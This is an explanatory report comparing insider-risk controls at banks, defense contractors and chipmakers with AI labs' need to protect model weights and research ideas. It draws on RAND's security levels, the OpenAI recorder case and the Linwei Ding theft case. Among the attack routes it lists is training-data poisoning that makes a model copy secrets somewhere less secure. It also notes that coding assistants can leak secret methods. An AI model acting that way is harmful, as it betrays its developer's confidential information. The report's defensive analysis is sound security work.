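# Insider-Risk Programs in Banking, Defense and Chipmaking as Models for AI Labs

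## What AI labs guard and what mature insider-risk programs are

An insider is an employee or contractor with authorized access to an organization's assets. An insider-risk program consists of the rules, staff and tools the organization uses to prevent, detect and handle harm by insiders. Banks, defense contractors and chipmakers have run such programs for decades. AI labs, the companies that develop the most advanced AI models, are newer to the problem. How much they can borrow from the older programs depends first on what they have to protect.

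An insider is anyone with authorized access, whatever their motive. An insider-risk program therefore has to deal with both the engineer who sells a file to a rival and the one who carelessly copies it home. Much of ordinary computer security is designed to keep out unauthorized people, so it is of limited help against insiders.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make a trained AI model work, stored as files. A developer produces them by training the model on thousands of chips for weeks or months, after spending a good deal of money on failed attempts. Someone who copies the finished files avoids that time and expense. The thief still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than training required, and can retrain the copy to remove the refusals and safeguards the developer built in. The developer cannot switch off or correct a copy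 on someone else's machines. Copying the files also leaves the originals in place, so nothing goes missing.

The size of a model's weights helps a lab protect them. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, but moving it out of a company's network is a large and unusual transfer, and only a few people ever have a reason to make it. A lab can therefore at least say where its weights are and who can reach them. The research organization RAND has defined five security levels for protecting weights, each matched to a more capable attacker than the last.

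Algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to train, are much harder to protect. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, and some is only in a few people's memories of which experiments failed. A valuable insight, such as the fact that a particular change to the training recipe works, may take only one sentence to pass on.

An insight that fits in one sentence can be worth stealing. Suppose a method halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Anyone who knows it can get twice as much out of the same chips, for the next model and probably the one after. Stolen weights, by comparison, lose much of their value when a better model comes out. But insights also spread legitimately, when rivals rediscover them, researchers publish them, or people change jobs. A secret method might therefore have given its owner only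 a few months' lead even if nobody had stolen it, which makes the loss from any one theft hard to estimate.

### Three sectors that already do this

Banks guard money and the records of who owns it. The person they fear is usually an employee, such as a loan officer who invents borrowers or a trader who hides losses. Such theft tends to leave a discrepancy in the books that an honest colleague could find, and the characteristic bank controls give colleagues the chance to find it. Segregation of duties assigns the steps of a risky process to different people, so that no one can complete and hide it alone. Mandatory leave requires an employee to be away for a continuous period while someone else does their work. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation send examiners into banks and can order them to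 fix weak controls, so a bank can't drop a control just because it is inconvenient.

Defense contractors guard classified information and weapons technology. Their main worry is that a foreign intelligence service, with money and patience, will recruit an employee or place one. Many therefore keep a counterintelligence office, a company unit that looks for attempts by foreign states or rivals to recruit, place or exploit insiders. The government, as the customer, makes its security rules a condition of classified work, and a company that fails to meet them can lose that work. The losses from insider theft can be serious even when prosecutors charge only commercial theft. Chenguang Gong, a former engineer at a Southern California company, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research firm in the Los Angeles area and pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets. According to the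 U.S. Attorney's Office in Los Angeles, the stolen technologies were for detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles, among other uses. Gong was sentenced to 46 months in prison.

Chipmakers guard chip designs and the recipes for manufacturing working chips. They fear that a competitor, sometimes backed by a state, will hire an engineer who brings those secrets along. Thieves also target designs directly. The Jerusalem Post, in *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*, reported the sentencing of a man working in Arizona who had admitted conspiring to steal semiconductor designs. For the most part, no regulator oversees how a chipmaker protects its secrets. The company protects them because its income depends on its lead over rivals, and because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.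 A chipmaker that let every employee and visitor read its recipes could lose that legal protection.

An AI lab faces the same kind of adversary as a defense contractor, but its incentives are mostly those of a chipmaker. It has a commercial reason to protect its secrets, but also one to release its next model before its rivals do, and the two can conflict. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, describes staff at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, who raised security concerns with its leaders and board even before the chatbot's launch in 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. They also complained that anyone with access to the company's code could read details of many projects unrelated to their own work. These are the recollections of unnamed people. OpenAI says it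 invests heavily in defending itself against insiders as well as outside attackers, and one source told Reuters that in August 2026 an executive moved a quarter of its production engineers onto security infrastructure.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI personnel found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The company concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Prosecutors connect the device to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026), which summarizes the Justice Department's announcement. Camera footage allegedly shows him near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. The complaint alleges that on October 5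 he went in and appeared to look behind the television. It also alleges that OpenAI's security staff opened an unattended bag in another room that day and found his wallet and identification with a second, similar recorder.

The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him that day. He is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign state. OpenAI says nobody took model weights, source code or customer data (Constantin, 2026, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*). It also says it used its own AI models to understand the device and identify who had planted it.

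The evidence of foreign ties in the case is largely messages and travel. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who, according to the Reuters report on AsiaOne, tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to identify OpenAI officials likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) quotes a May 2026 exchange in which the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan allegedly replied "100." He and his family had one-way bookings to Saudi Arabia for October 12, and prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought the tickets his wife and infant son used to leave, as CBS News reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in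 office*.

A friendly reply to a recruiter is weak evidence of spying, because trying to hire an engineer is legal and happens constantly in this industry. But a counterintelligence office would want to hear about such contact early, while the engineer still has a badge and before anyone has found a device.

No court has yet ruled on whether Alfozan did what prosecutors allege. 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, says he pleaded not guilty in November and his trial is due to begin in January 2027. The rulings so far concern only whether he is held in custody until then. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered him detained, troubled by a letter in which the Saudi consulate offered to cover his bond, whatever the amount. On November 24, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're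 talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*.

The two sides disagree about the evidence. In the motion that won Alfozan's release, the defense wrote that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume the investigation complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On November 25 they asked the court to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the hearing was set for December 3. By then, Focal News reported, they were also alleging that investigators had found dozens of recordings of meetings, many of which may contain trade secrets,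 along with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content.

If that last allegation is true, somebody would have been recording for some time before anyone looked behind the television on September 30. The room hosted confidential technical and strategic meetings, and even very strict security for the model weights would not have stopped a recorder from picking up what people said there.

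### Linwei Ding and Google's training infrastructure

The case against Linwei Ding has gone further through the courts, so more of the account rests on findings rather than allegations. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. A jury found that between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network and uploaded them to a personal cloud account, as Axios reported in *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026). Prosecutors said the material covered the hardware and software platform that let Google's data centers train large AI models. Some of it was chip blueprints meant to reduce Google's dependence on Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the terms used above, Ding took algorithmic insights,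 or at least the engineering knowledge of how to train models well and cheaply.

The copying began while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. While still employed by Google, he discussed becoming that company's chief technology officer, then founded his own company in 2023 and acted as its chief executive. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors said he had told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. His lawyers argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported at the close of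 the trial.

In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, ruling that the evidence did not prove Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria let the theft convictions stand and called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

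On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him $2,500 according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government sanctioned his company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, an investor in Chinese startups.

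The word "feeble" should alarm anyone designing an insider-risk program, because a disorganized thief kept copying for the better part of a year and took thousands of pages. His sentence was light compared with the ten-year maximum on each theft count, and it came more than four years after the first uploads. Gong, the missile-sensor engineer, got nearly four times as long for a single count. Two prison sentences are too few to establish what is typical, but a lab would be unwise to rely on the fear of prison to prevent theft. Neither case indicates how often insiders steal from AI developers, since only detected thefts can reach a court.

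### The example lab

AI labs seldom publish how many of their people can access what, so this report uses an invented company, the example lab, for its calculations, and every figure about it is invented. The example lab has 2,000 employees, including 500 researchers and 40 administrators of the systems that hold model weights.

In this example, someone is more likely to try to steal the algorithmic insights than the other asset, because more people have access to them. Assume that each person has a 1-in-1,000 chance in any year of trying to steal what they can reach, and that people decide independently. The chance that at least one of the 40 administrators tries is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4 percent. For the 500 researchers, who carry the algorithmic insights in their heads, it is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 percent. The 1-in-1,000 figure is invented, and real people are not independent, since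 a recruiter who succeeds with one engineer may well try that engineer's friends. But the gap between 4 and 39 percent comes entirely from the headcounts. The example lab could ask 40 administrators to accept controls that it would struggle to impose on 500 researchers.

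## Testing whether a control will work for model weights or research ideas

Bank tellers count their cash at the end of a shift and compare the total with the day's records. If someone has taken money, the two numbers differ. Counting files at an AI lab would not reveal that someone had copied one, because the original would still be there. Many of the controls that banks, defense contractors and chipmakers use also depend on a property of the thing they protect. If a lab adopts one without checking that its own assets have that property, the extra paperwork may not make them any safer.

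The five questions below are a way to check whether a control will work for model weights or research ideas. They come from this report, not from RAND, a regulator or any of the three industries.

1. Does the loss show in records? Missing money does. A copied file leaves at most an entry in a computer log. If a control works by having a second person look through the records, there has to be something in them to find.
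2. Is the harm reversible? A bank can often recall a payment, claim on its insurance or refund the customer, so catching the thief a month later is still worth a good deal. Where the harm is permanent, a control has to work before the asset leaves.
3. Does the dangerous act divide into steps? A bank payment does, which is why segregation of duties works there. Telling a friend something over dinner is a single step.
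4. Can the work continue under the restriction? If a rule stops people from doing their jobs, they will find a way around it or their managers will drop it.
5. Who enforces the rule? A company that answers to no examiner can waive its own rule the week before a product launch.

The test is whether the lab's asset has whichever of these five properties the control relies on in its home industry. It doesn't need to have all five. For example, the cash count relies almost entirely on records, so it fails if the lab's records are inadequate, but a locked door doesn't depend on them.

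The table gives answers for five assets. The answers are judgments about the typical case, and those in the last two columns rely on RAND's two studies of AI security.

| | Bank payment | Classified document | Chip process recipe | Weights file | Research idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the loss show in records? | Yes, the accounts stop balancing | Yes for a missing original, no for a photograph of it | Only in download logs | Only in transfer logs, but the transfer is very large | No, if it leaves in conversation |
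| Is the harm reversible? | Often | No, though a government can change its plans | No, though a court can award damages | No | No, though rivals may find the idea anyway |
| Does the dangerous act divide into steps? | Yes | Partly: removing it does, remembering it does not | Partly: different engineers can hold different stages | Yes | No |
| Can the work continue under the restriction? | Yes, with a short delay | Yes, slowly | Mostly | Mostly, since few people need the file itself | Only with difficulty |
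| Who enforces the rule? | Bank examiners | The government, as customer | The company | Mostly the lab | Mostly the lab |

These answers make a weights file more like a bank payment than a research idea. A lab can require a second person's approval before anyone exports the weights, and most of its staff can do their jobs without having the file. The main difference is that a lab cannot get stolen weights back. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. A control that detects a theft a month late may still identify the thief, but it is much less useful for weights than for payments.

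### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of leading AI companies and six government information security specialists. From the interviews and published sources, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, ranging from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. Most had already worked in real attacks on digital systems. RAND also included some that most of the experts who commented thought likely to emerge, and a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

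The protection a lab needs depends on who is attacking it, so RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Size of the operation | Budget, up to | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some security skill, for several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
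| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with far fewer resources | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 specialists, for a year, with a state's support | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, for years, with methods ahead of public knowledge | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

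The five security levels are based on the attacker classes. A system at level 1 can probably stop class 1 attackers, a system at level 2 can probably stop most class 2 attackers, and so on. The definition of level 5 is weaker, requiring only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most class 5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build a level 5 system.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. Level 1 is ordinary good practice, such as requiring more than a password to log in. At level 2 the weights stay on servers and never go onto a laptop. At level 3 authorized people can reach the weights only through software that lets them use the model but makes copying it difficult, and sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. Level 4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the servers. At level 5 the weights, except for the copies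 that serve customers, sit on a completely isolated network with protection equal to what the US government requires for its most closely held intelligence.

The limit on outgoing data suits model weights but is useless for research ideas. Suppose the example lab caps the flow out of its weight servers at one megabyte per second, an invented figure. A thief using the whole allowance would need about 23 days to copy a two-terabyte file, which gives the lab time to notice. A research idea written in a 200-character sentence would get out in less than a thousandth of a second. Even for weights, RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless for legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful.

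### Why insiders are in class 3

RAND put insiders in class 3 with criminal gangs because a lab has to spend about as much to defend itself robustly against either. An insider acting alone has far less than the ten people and million dollars that a gang in that class might have, but the insider's access makes up for the lack of money and skill. The judge in Linwei Ding's case called his theft from Google "feeble", but Ding already had access to material that a skilled gang might have spent months trying to reach. The defenses against insiders and gangs overlap only in part, so level 3 includes measures against both.

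RAND left insiders out of the level 2 threat model, though it called them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A lab at level 2 can therefore truthfully report that it meets a recognized benchmark even if it has no adequate defense against its own staff.

The grouping also handles recruited insiders poorly. An employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service has an insider's access and a state's money and training, and so belongs to two classes at once. This matters because RAND's feasibility scores depend on the attacker's class. The scores run from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance that an operation succeeds) to 5 (more than 80 percent). Bribing an employee or otherwise winning their cooperation scores 1 for classes 1 and 2, 4 for classes 3 and 4, and 5 for class 5. Getting a trained agent hired scores 1 for classes 1 through 3, 3 for class 4, and 5 for class 5. A lab at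 level 3 has prepared for an employee who holds a grudge or has found a buyer, but RAND reserves its advanced insider-risk program, which includes occasional tests of employees' integrity, for level 4.

These scores are better for ranking threats than for calculating odds. They are rounded summaries of opinion, most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and only two of the 32 experts specialized in insider threats. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with level 1 security, so a better-defended lab should do better. An attack also counts as a success even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights.

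The experts also disagreed about how many people should have authorized access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab must cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. With the same invented odds as before, cutting the example lab's administrators from 40 to 15 would lower its yearly chance of an attempted theft from about 4 percent to about 1.5 percent. The other 25 would still need to work with the model. RAND's solution is the restricted software of level 3, which lets people use a model without being able to copy it.

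### Why ideas leak where weights do not

RAND left algorithmic insights out of the 2024 study partly because they seemed harder to defend than model weights. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the design of the network before training, and many more people need to know it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied the same framework to these insights.

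The researchers recruited 20 experts for a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, half of whom took part remotely by filling in worksheets, and interviewed eight experts at greater length. The experts judged whether each class of attacker could manage each route and whether defenses could stop it. The researchers converted these yes-or-no answers to a five-point scale and subtracted one score from the other to find where a draft security level was too weak or needlessly strict. A high score here seems to mean that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it was likely to succeed, so the scores are not comparable with those of 2024. Readers can't check the scores because the full set is missing from the appendix that should contain it.

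Of the 20 panel members, only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, including three who specialized in attacks through people. The panel was therefore well placed to judge how secrets get out, but less so to judge whether researchers could still work under the proposed restrictions, which is the fourth question of the test. Its members disagreed over whether the strictest measures were worth the lost productivity.

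Brass-Gershovich and colleagues arrived at 44 attack routes, of which they describe 38 as inherited from the work on weights and six as specific to insights. The count is looser than it sounds. Seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants are among the inherited 38, for instance, although neither appears on the 2024 list. The six new routes are still informative:

- former employees who take their knowledge with them
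- elicitation, in which a spy steers a friendly conversation so that the other person gives something away without realizing it
- watching or listening from outside the building
- recording devices inside the building
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- poisoned training data that causes a model to copy secrets to a less secure place later on

Only the last of these is an attack on a computer system. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published the list in July 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI personnel found a recorder behind a conference-room television.

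Most of these routes would be nearly useless for stealing weights, since nobody can read two terabytes of numbers off a screen or repeat them in conversation. But an idea may fit in a few lines of code or a diagram on a whiteboard. The 2026 report cites experiments from 2016 in which hired testers tried to collect sensitive information at 46 companies just by looking around. They succeeded in 91 percent of their attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The testers were not looking for AI research, but research displayed on monitors in an open-plan office would hardly be more difficult to collect this way.

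Their small size is only part of the reason research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. People can use a model's answers without having its weights, so a lab can keep the weights on a few servers behind restrictive software. Researchers improving a training method have to know the method. They also discuss it with colleagues, write it up in shared documents and keep code for it on their own machines, all of which create more places to steal it from. Dividing the ideas into compartments, the central remedy in the framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, limits how much any one person can give away but doesn't stop that person from talking.

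Researchers may also give away protected ideas without recognizing it, because AI research has a culture of open discussion and the line between a publishable detail and a protected one is often unclear to the person speaking. Former employees may not even realize that something they know is proprietary, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who also found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example of a valuable idea that is hard to protect is the attention mechanism behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

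The experts rated attacks through people as the most serious category. They also thought several routes were feasible for every class of attacker, down to the amateur with $1,000: exposed passwords and keys, badly configured systems, former employees, tricking staff into helping, and tampering with the outside software that AI developers rely on. These work for amateurs because the defender has been careless, so a lab can address many of them without a large security budget. Internal AI tools are a newer worry, because a coding assistant with access to a company's entire codebase can reveal a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to open the files it came from.

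The 2026 report has five separate levels for insights, which build on the levels for weights, and a lab may choose a different level for each asset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an organization that holds its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 because it expects thieves to go after the weights. Level 2 for insights includes security training and exit procedures for staff, but it is meant to stop the outside opportunists of class 2, and an insider-risk program becomes essential only at level 3. An organization that made this choice would have its weakest protection against the people who already know its ideas.

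## Screening applicants and sharing records of dismissals

A US bank must check whether an applicant for a teller job has a conviction for theft or fraud. When a US brokerage fires a broker, it must report the reason to its regulator, and anyone can look the broker up online. No law requires AI labs to do either, so each lab's managers decide how thoroughly to check applicants. The financial rules have been in place for decades, long enough for researchers, brokers and employers to find out where they fail.

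### Barring people with convictions

Under Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, people convicted of crimes involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering may not work for, own, control or otherwise take part in the affairs of an insured bank unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) consents in writing. The ban also covers people who entered a pretrial diversion program, in which a defendant typically accepts conditions such as community service and the prosecutor drops the charge. Banks must check each applicant's history and document the check. Shapiro and Norwillo (2024), in *FDIC Approves Final Rule to Update Its Section 19 Regulations*, put the fine for knowingly breaking the rule at $1 million a day.

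Congress narrowed the ban in December 2022, and the FDIC updated its own rules to match, effective October 2024. According to the FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act Report to Congress*, the ban now ends for most offenses seven years after the offense or five years after release from prison. For people who offended at 21 or younger, it ends 30 months after sentencing. Drug possession and misdemeanors more than a year old no longer count as crimes of dishonesty, and the ban doesn't cover expunged or sealed convictions. Certain listed federal crimes still carry a ban of at least ten years.

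The FDIC's own figures suggest that the old ban caught many people whom the agency did not consider dangerous, so banks probably lost little protection when the law changed. In the five years before the change, the FDIC acted on 345 complete applications for consent. It approved 276 and denied none, although some applicants withdrew because they expected a denial. Of the 12 complete applications that were pending when the law changed or arrived afterwards, the agency returned ten because the applicants no longer needed consent.

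Foreign convictions count as well, but the rule is weaker here because many countries restrict criminal background checks. According to Shapiro and Norwillo, a bank facing such a restriction can ask the applicant about foreign offenses and note the obstacle in its file. That may satisfy an examiner, but the bank still doesn't know whether the applicant has a record. AI labs recruit researchers worldwide and would face this obstacle more often than a bank hiring tellers in Ohio.

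### Fingerprints and industry bans

Searching for a criminal record by name is unreliable, because people share names and change them. Rule 17f-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, therefore requires brokerages to fingerprint most of their staff and submit the prints for a check against the FBI's criminal files. Staff are exempt if they don't sell securities, don't regularly handle money, securities or the original records of them, and don't supervise anyone who does. The check can find an applicant's arrest under another name, but it can't flag someone who has never been arrested, and a foreign intelligence service would presumably pick such a person when choosing an engineer to send to a lab.

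A lab can't easily copy the fingerprint rule, because the FBI opens its criminal files to private employers only where a law authorizes it. Such laws cover banks and brokerages but not AI developers as a group. A lab normally buys a report from a commercial screening company, which searches court records by name and date of birth.

Bank regulators can also ban a person from the whole industry without waiting for a conviction. To issue a prohibition order, the regulator must show misconduct, such as a broken law or a breach of duty. It must also show that the misconduct harmed the bank or its depositors, or benefited the person, and that the person acted dishonestly or with willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The accused can demand a hearing. Regulators publish the orders, so any bank can look up an applicant's name.

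An AI lab can fire an engineer for copying files but has no way to keep that engineer out of other labs. A prohibition order depends on a formal hearing and an agency with the power to investigate, and no agency has that role for AI developers.

### How a broker's dismissal becomes public

When a brokerage fires a broker for, say, moving a client's money without permission, it has 30 days to file a Form U5, the industry's termination notice. The form goes to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC supervises. Lieberman's *Form U5 Defamation Claims on the Rise at FINRA* describes the steps. The firm picks one of five reasons: voluntary, deceased, permitted to resign, discharged or other. If it picks "discharged", it must add a written explanation. It then answers questions about investigations, internal reviews, criminal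 charges, customer claims and allegations of fraud or theft, and sends the broker a copy of the form.

The separate questions make it harder for a firm to let someone leave quietly. If the broker had resigned on February 28 after a client's accusation, the firm would still have to disclose that the resignation followed an allegation. Under FINRA's *Regulatory Events Reporting* guidance, this applies even when someone outside the firm made the allegation. A firm with an open internal review must disclose it and file an amendment when the review ends.

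The form goes into the Central Registration Depository, FINRA's licensing database, which regulators and hiring firms consult. FINRA also publishes reports from the database on BrokerCheck, a free website where clients can look up advisers. Together these make up a termination registry, a shared industry record of why people left their employers. According to Lieberman, the broker can force a correction only by bringing a defamation claim against the old firm in FINRA's arbitration system.

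Most tellers and loan officers have no Form U5. For them, banks rely on a narrower legal protection, 12 U.S.C. 1828(w), which Congress added in 2001. It lets a bank respond to another insured bank's request for a reference by stating in writing that a current or former employee may have been involved in illegal activity. The bank doesn't have to disclose anything, and it loses the protection if it acts with malice. There is no central file, so the hiring bank has to know whom to ask, and an applicant can keep it from contacting a former employer by leaving that job off the résumé.

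### Repeat offenders and erased records

BrokerCheck gives researchers an unusual chance to see what happens after a dismissal. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used its data to follow every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. It found that 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average adviser.

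A record is therefore useful to an employer who wants to avoid trouble, but some employers apparently don't. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of those were working in the industry again within a year. The firms that hired them could have checked their records in the same database as everyone else. These firms also tended to have more misconduct among their existing staff.

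The study is a limited test of the registry. It counted customer complaints that firms settled, and a firm may settle with a customer who is wrong because fighting costs more. It also had no comparable industry without a registry, so it could not show how many more offenders would have found new jobs without one.

Brokers can also ask arbitrators to erase customer complaints from the database. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had succeeded in erasing a complaint were more than three times as likely to commit new misconduct as the average broker, which suggests that some of the erased complaints were true. FINRA tightened the procedure in 2023 and now requires three arbitrators to agree unanimously before granting most such requests.

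### When the employer writes the record

Entries can be erased because some are wrong, and the former employer who writes them may have a reason to make them wrong. In 2016, regulators fined Wells Fargo because its staff had opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. Several former employees then told reporters that the bank had fired them for reporting the practice or refusing to join in. Some, who were registered to sell securities, also complained that their Forms U5 had arrived late or gave inaccurate or incomplete reasons for the dismissal.

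FINRA responded by opening a dedicated phone line and email address for 90 days and asking former employees to come forward. It had not found that the bank retaliated. But the complaint shows how a firm can punish a whistleblower twice, first by firing the person and then by writing the official explanation that the next employer reads in the registry.

In a later case, arbitrators found that the actions of at least one manager had led Wells Fargo Advisors, the bank's brokerage arm, to amend the Form U5 of Aaron Olson, an adviser who had left in 2020. They called the amendment "both vindictive and defamatory in nature". InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo Advisors deemed 'vindictive' in arbitration win for adviser* (2022) reported that Olson won $1.43 million, including $400,000 in punitive damages, after the panel subtracted a debt he owed the firm. Wells Fargo Advisors said it was disappointed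 and believed it had followed FINRA's requirements.

Brokerages say the system is unfair to them too. *Form U5 Defamation Claims for Money Damages* (2024), a letter to FINRA from SIFMA, the industry's main trade association, points out that FINRA makes firms file the form and then lets former employees sue over what the firms wrote. SIFMA wrote that FINRA's arbitrators get no guidance on what counts as defamation and may be treating unflattering statements as false. It argued that large awards push firms to disclose as little as the rules permit, and it asked for qualified immunity, which would protect firms that report in good faith.

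SIFMA represents the firms that pay these awards, but employers' lawyers also advise caution. Lieberman recommends short, unemotional explanations in standard "coded" phrases, such as a note that a dismissal was "not a compliance or securities related violation." New York gives firms absolute protection for what they write on the form, while most states protect only statements made in good faith. But arbitrators often hear all the evidence before considering whether any protection applies.

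The brokers and the firms could both be right. A manager with a grudge can damage a career with one paragraph about a dismissal, though a careful legal department can word it so that the next employer learns almost nothing.

### What a clean background check is worth

Employers outside brokerage mostly depend on background checks. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases, each the largest workplace fraud that an ACFE member had recently investigated. In these cases, 64 percent of the employers had run a background check on the perpetrator before hiring, and 88 percent of those checks found no problems. Together, these figures imply that about 56 percent of the perpetrators had passed a background check.

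The study includes only people who were hired and then committed fraud. It leaves out anyone rejected because of a background check, so the figure can't show that these checks are useless.

Suppose the example lab checks 1,000 applicants, ten of whom would steal from it, and hires everyone who passes. If the check exposes eight of the ten, the lab hires two thieves. If it exposes none, the lab hires all ten. In both cases, a survey of the lab's thieves would find that 100 percent had passed the check, so the survey can't distinguish a good check from a worthless one. To measure how much theft checks prevent, someone would have to know how the rejected applicants would have behaved.

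Only 4 percent of the perpetrators in the survey had a previous fraud conviction, so even a strict version of Section 19 would have excluded few of them. Another 14 percent or so had been disciplined for fraud at work, and in 45 percent of those cases a previous employer had imposed at least some of the discipline. A registry with a complete record of such discipline would therefore have flagged about 6 percent of all the perpetrators. Like the 56 percent figure, this estimate leaves out people whom a bad reference had already kept from getting hired.

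The share may also be low because some employers don't report fraud. Employers referred 54 percent of the cases to law enforcement, down from 69 percent in 2008, and about a third of those who made no referral cited fear of bad publicity. Mason Wilder, ACFE's research director, said in Security Management's *New Report Highlights Limitations of Relying on Background Screening* (2026) that fraudsters who escape prosecution can look for the same weakness at their next employer, where a background check would find no record of the fraud.

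Checks also go out of date. In the ACFE data, only 10 percent of perpetrators had worked for the victim for less than a year, and 21 percent had been there for more than ten. Linwei Ding had been at Google for about three years when he began copying files. There may have been no warning signs for even a perfect check to find when Google hired him.

Some employers also ignore what they find. Twelve percent of the checks turned up a warning sign, and the employers hired those people anyway. They make up nearly 8 percent of all the perpetrators. A lab that is desperate for a particular engineer will be tempted to do the same. It could decide beforehand who can approve a hire despite a warning, and make sure that person isn't the manager with the vacancy.

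### Vetting at AI labs

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told investors in its 2026 securities filing that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the passage and reports that the company also warned that states and competitors might pressure its staff after they joined.

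A false identity can defeat an ordinary background check. In July 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean software engineer who was using a stolen American identity. The applicant had passed four video interviews, and the background check came back clean because it covered the real American. The company noticed only when the new hire's work laptop started loading malicious software. Section 19 and its exceptions don't help in such a case, because the record being checked belongs to someone else.

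A lab can verify applicants' identities fairly cheaply. It can require a new employee to appear in person before receiving a laptop, and compare the person's face with the identity document and the interview recordings. It can call former managers on numbers it finds itself rather than numbers the applicant supplies. Researchers are easier to verify than most people because they have published papers and have co-authors who can confirm that they exist and did the work. An administrator of the servers that store model weights may have no public record, so the lab should check such applicants more thoroughly.

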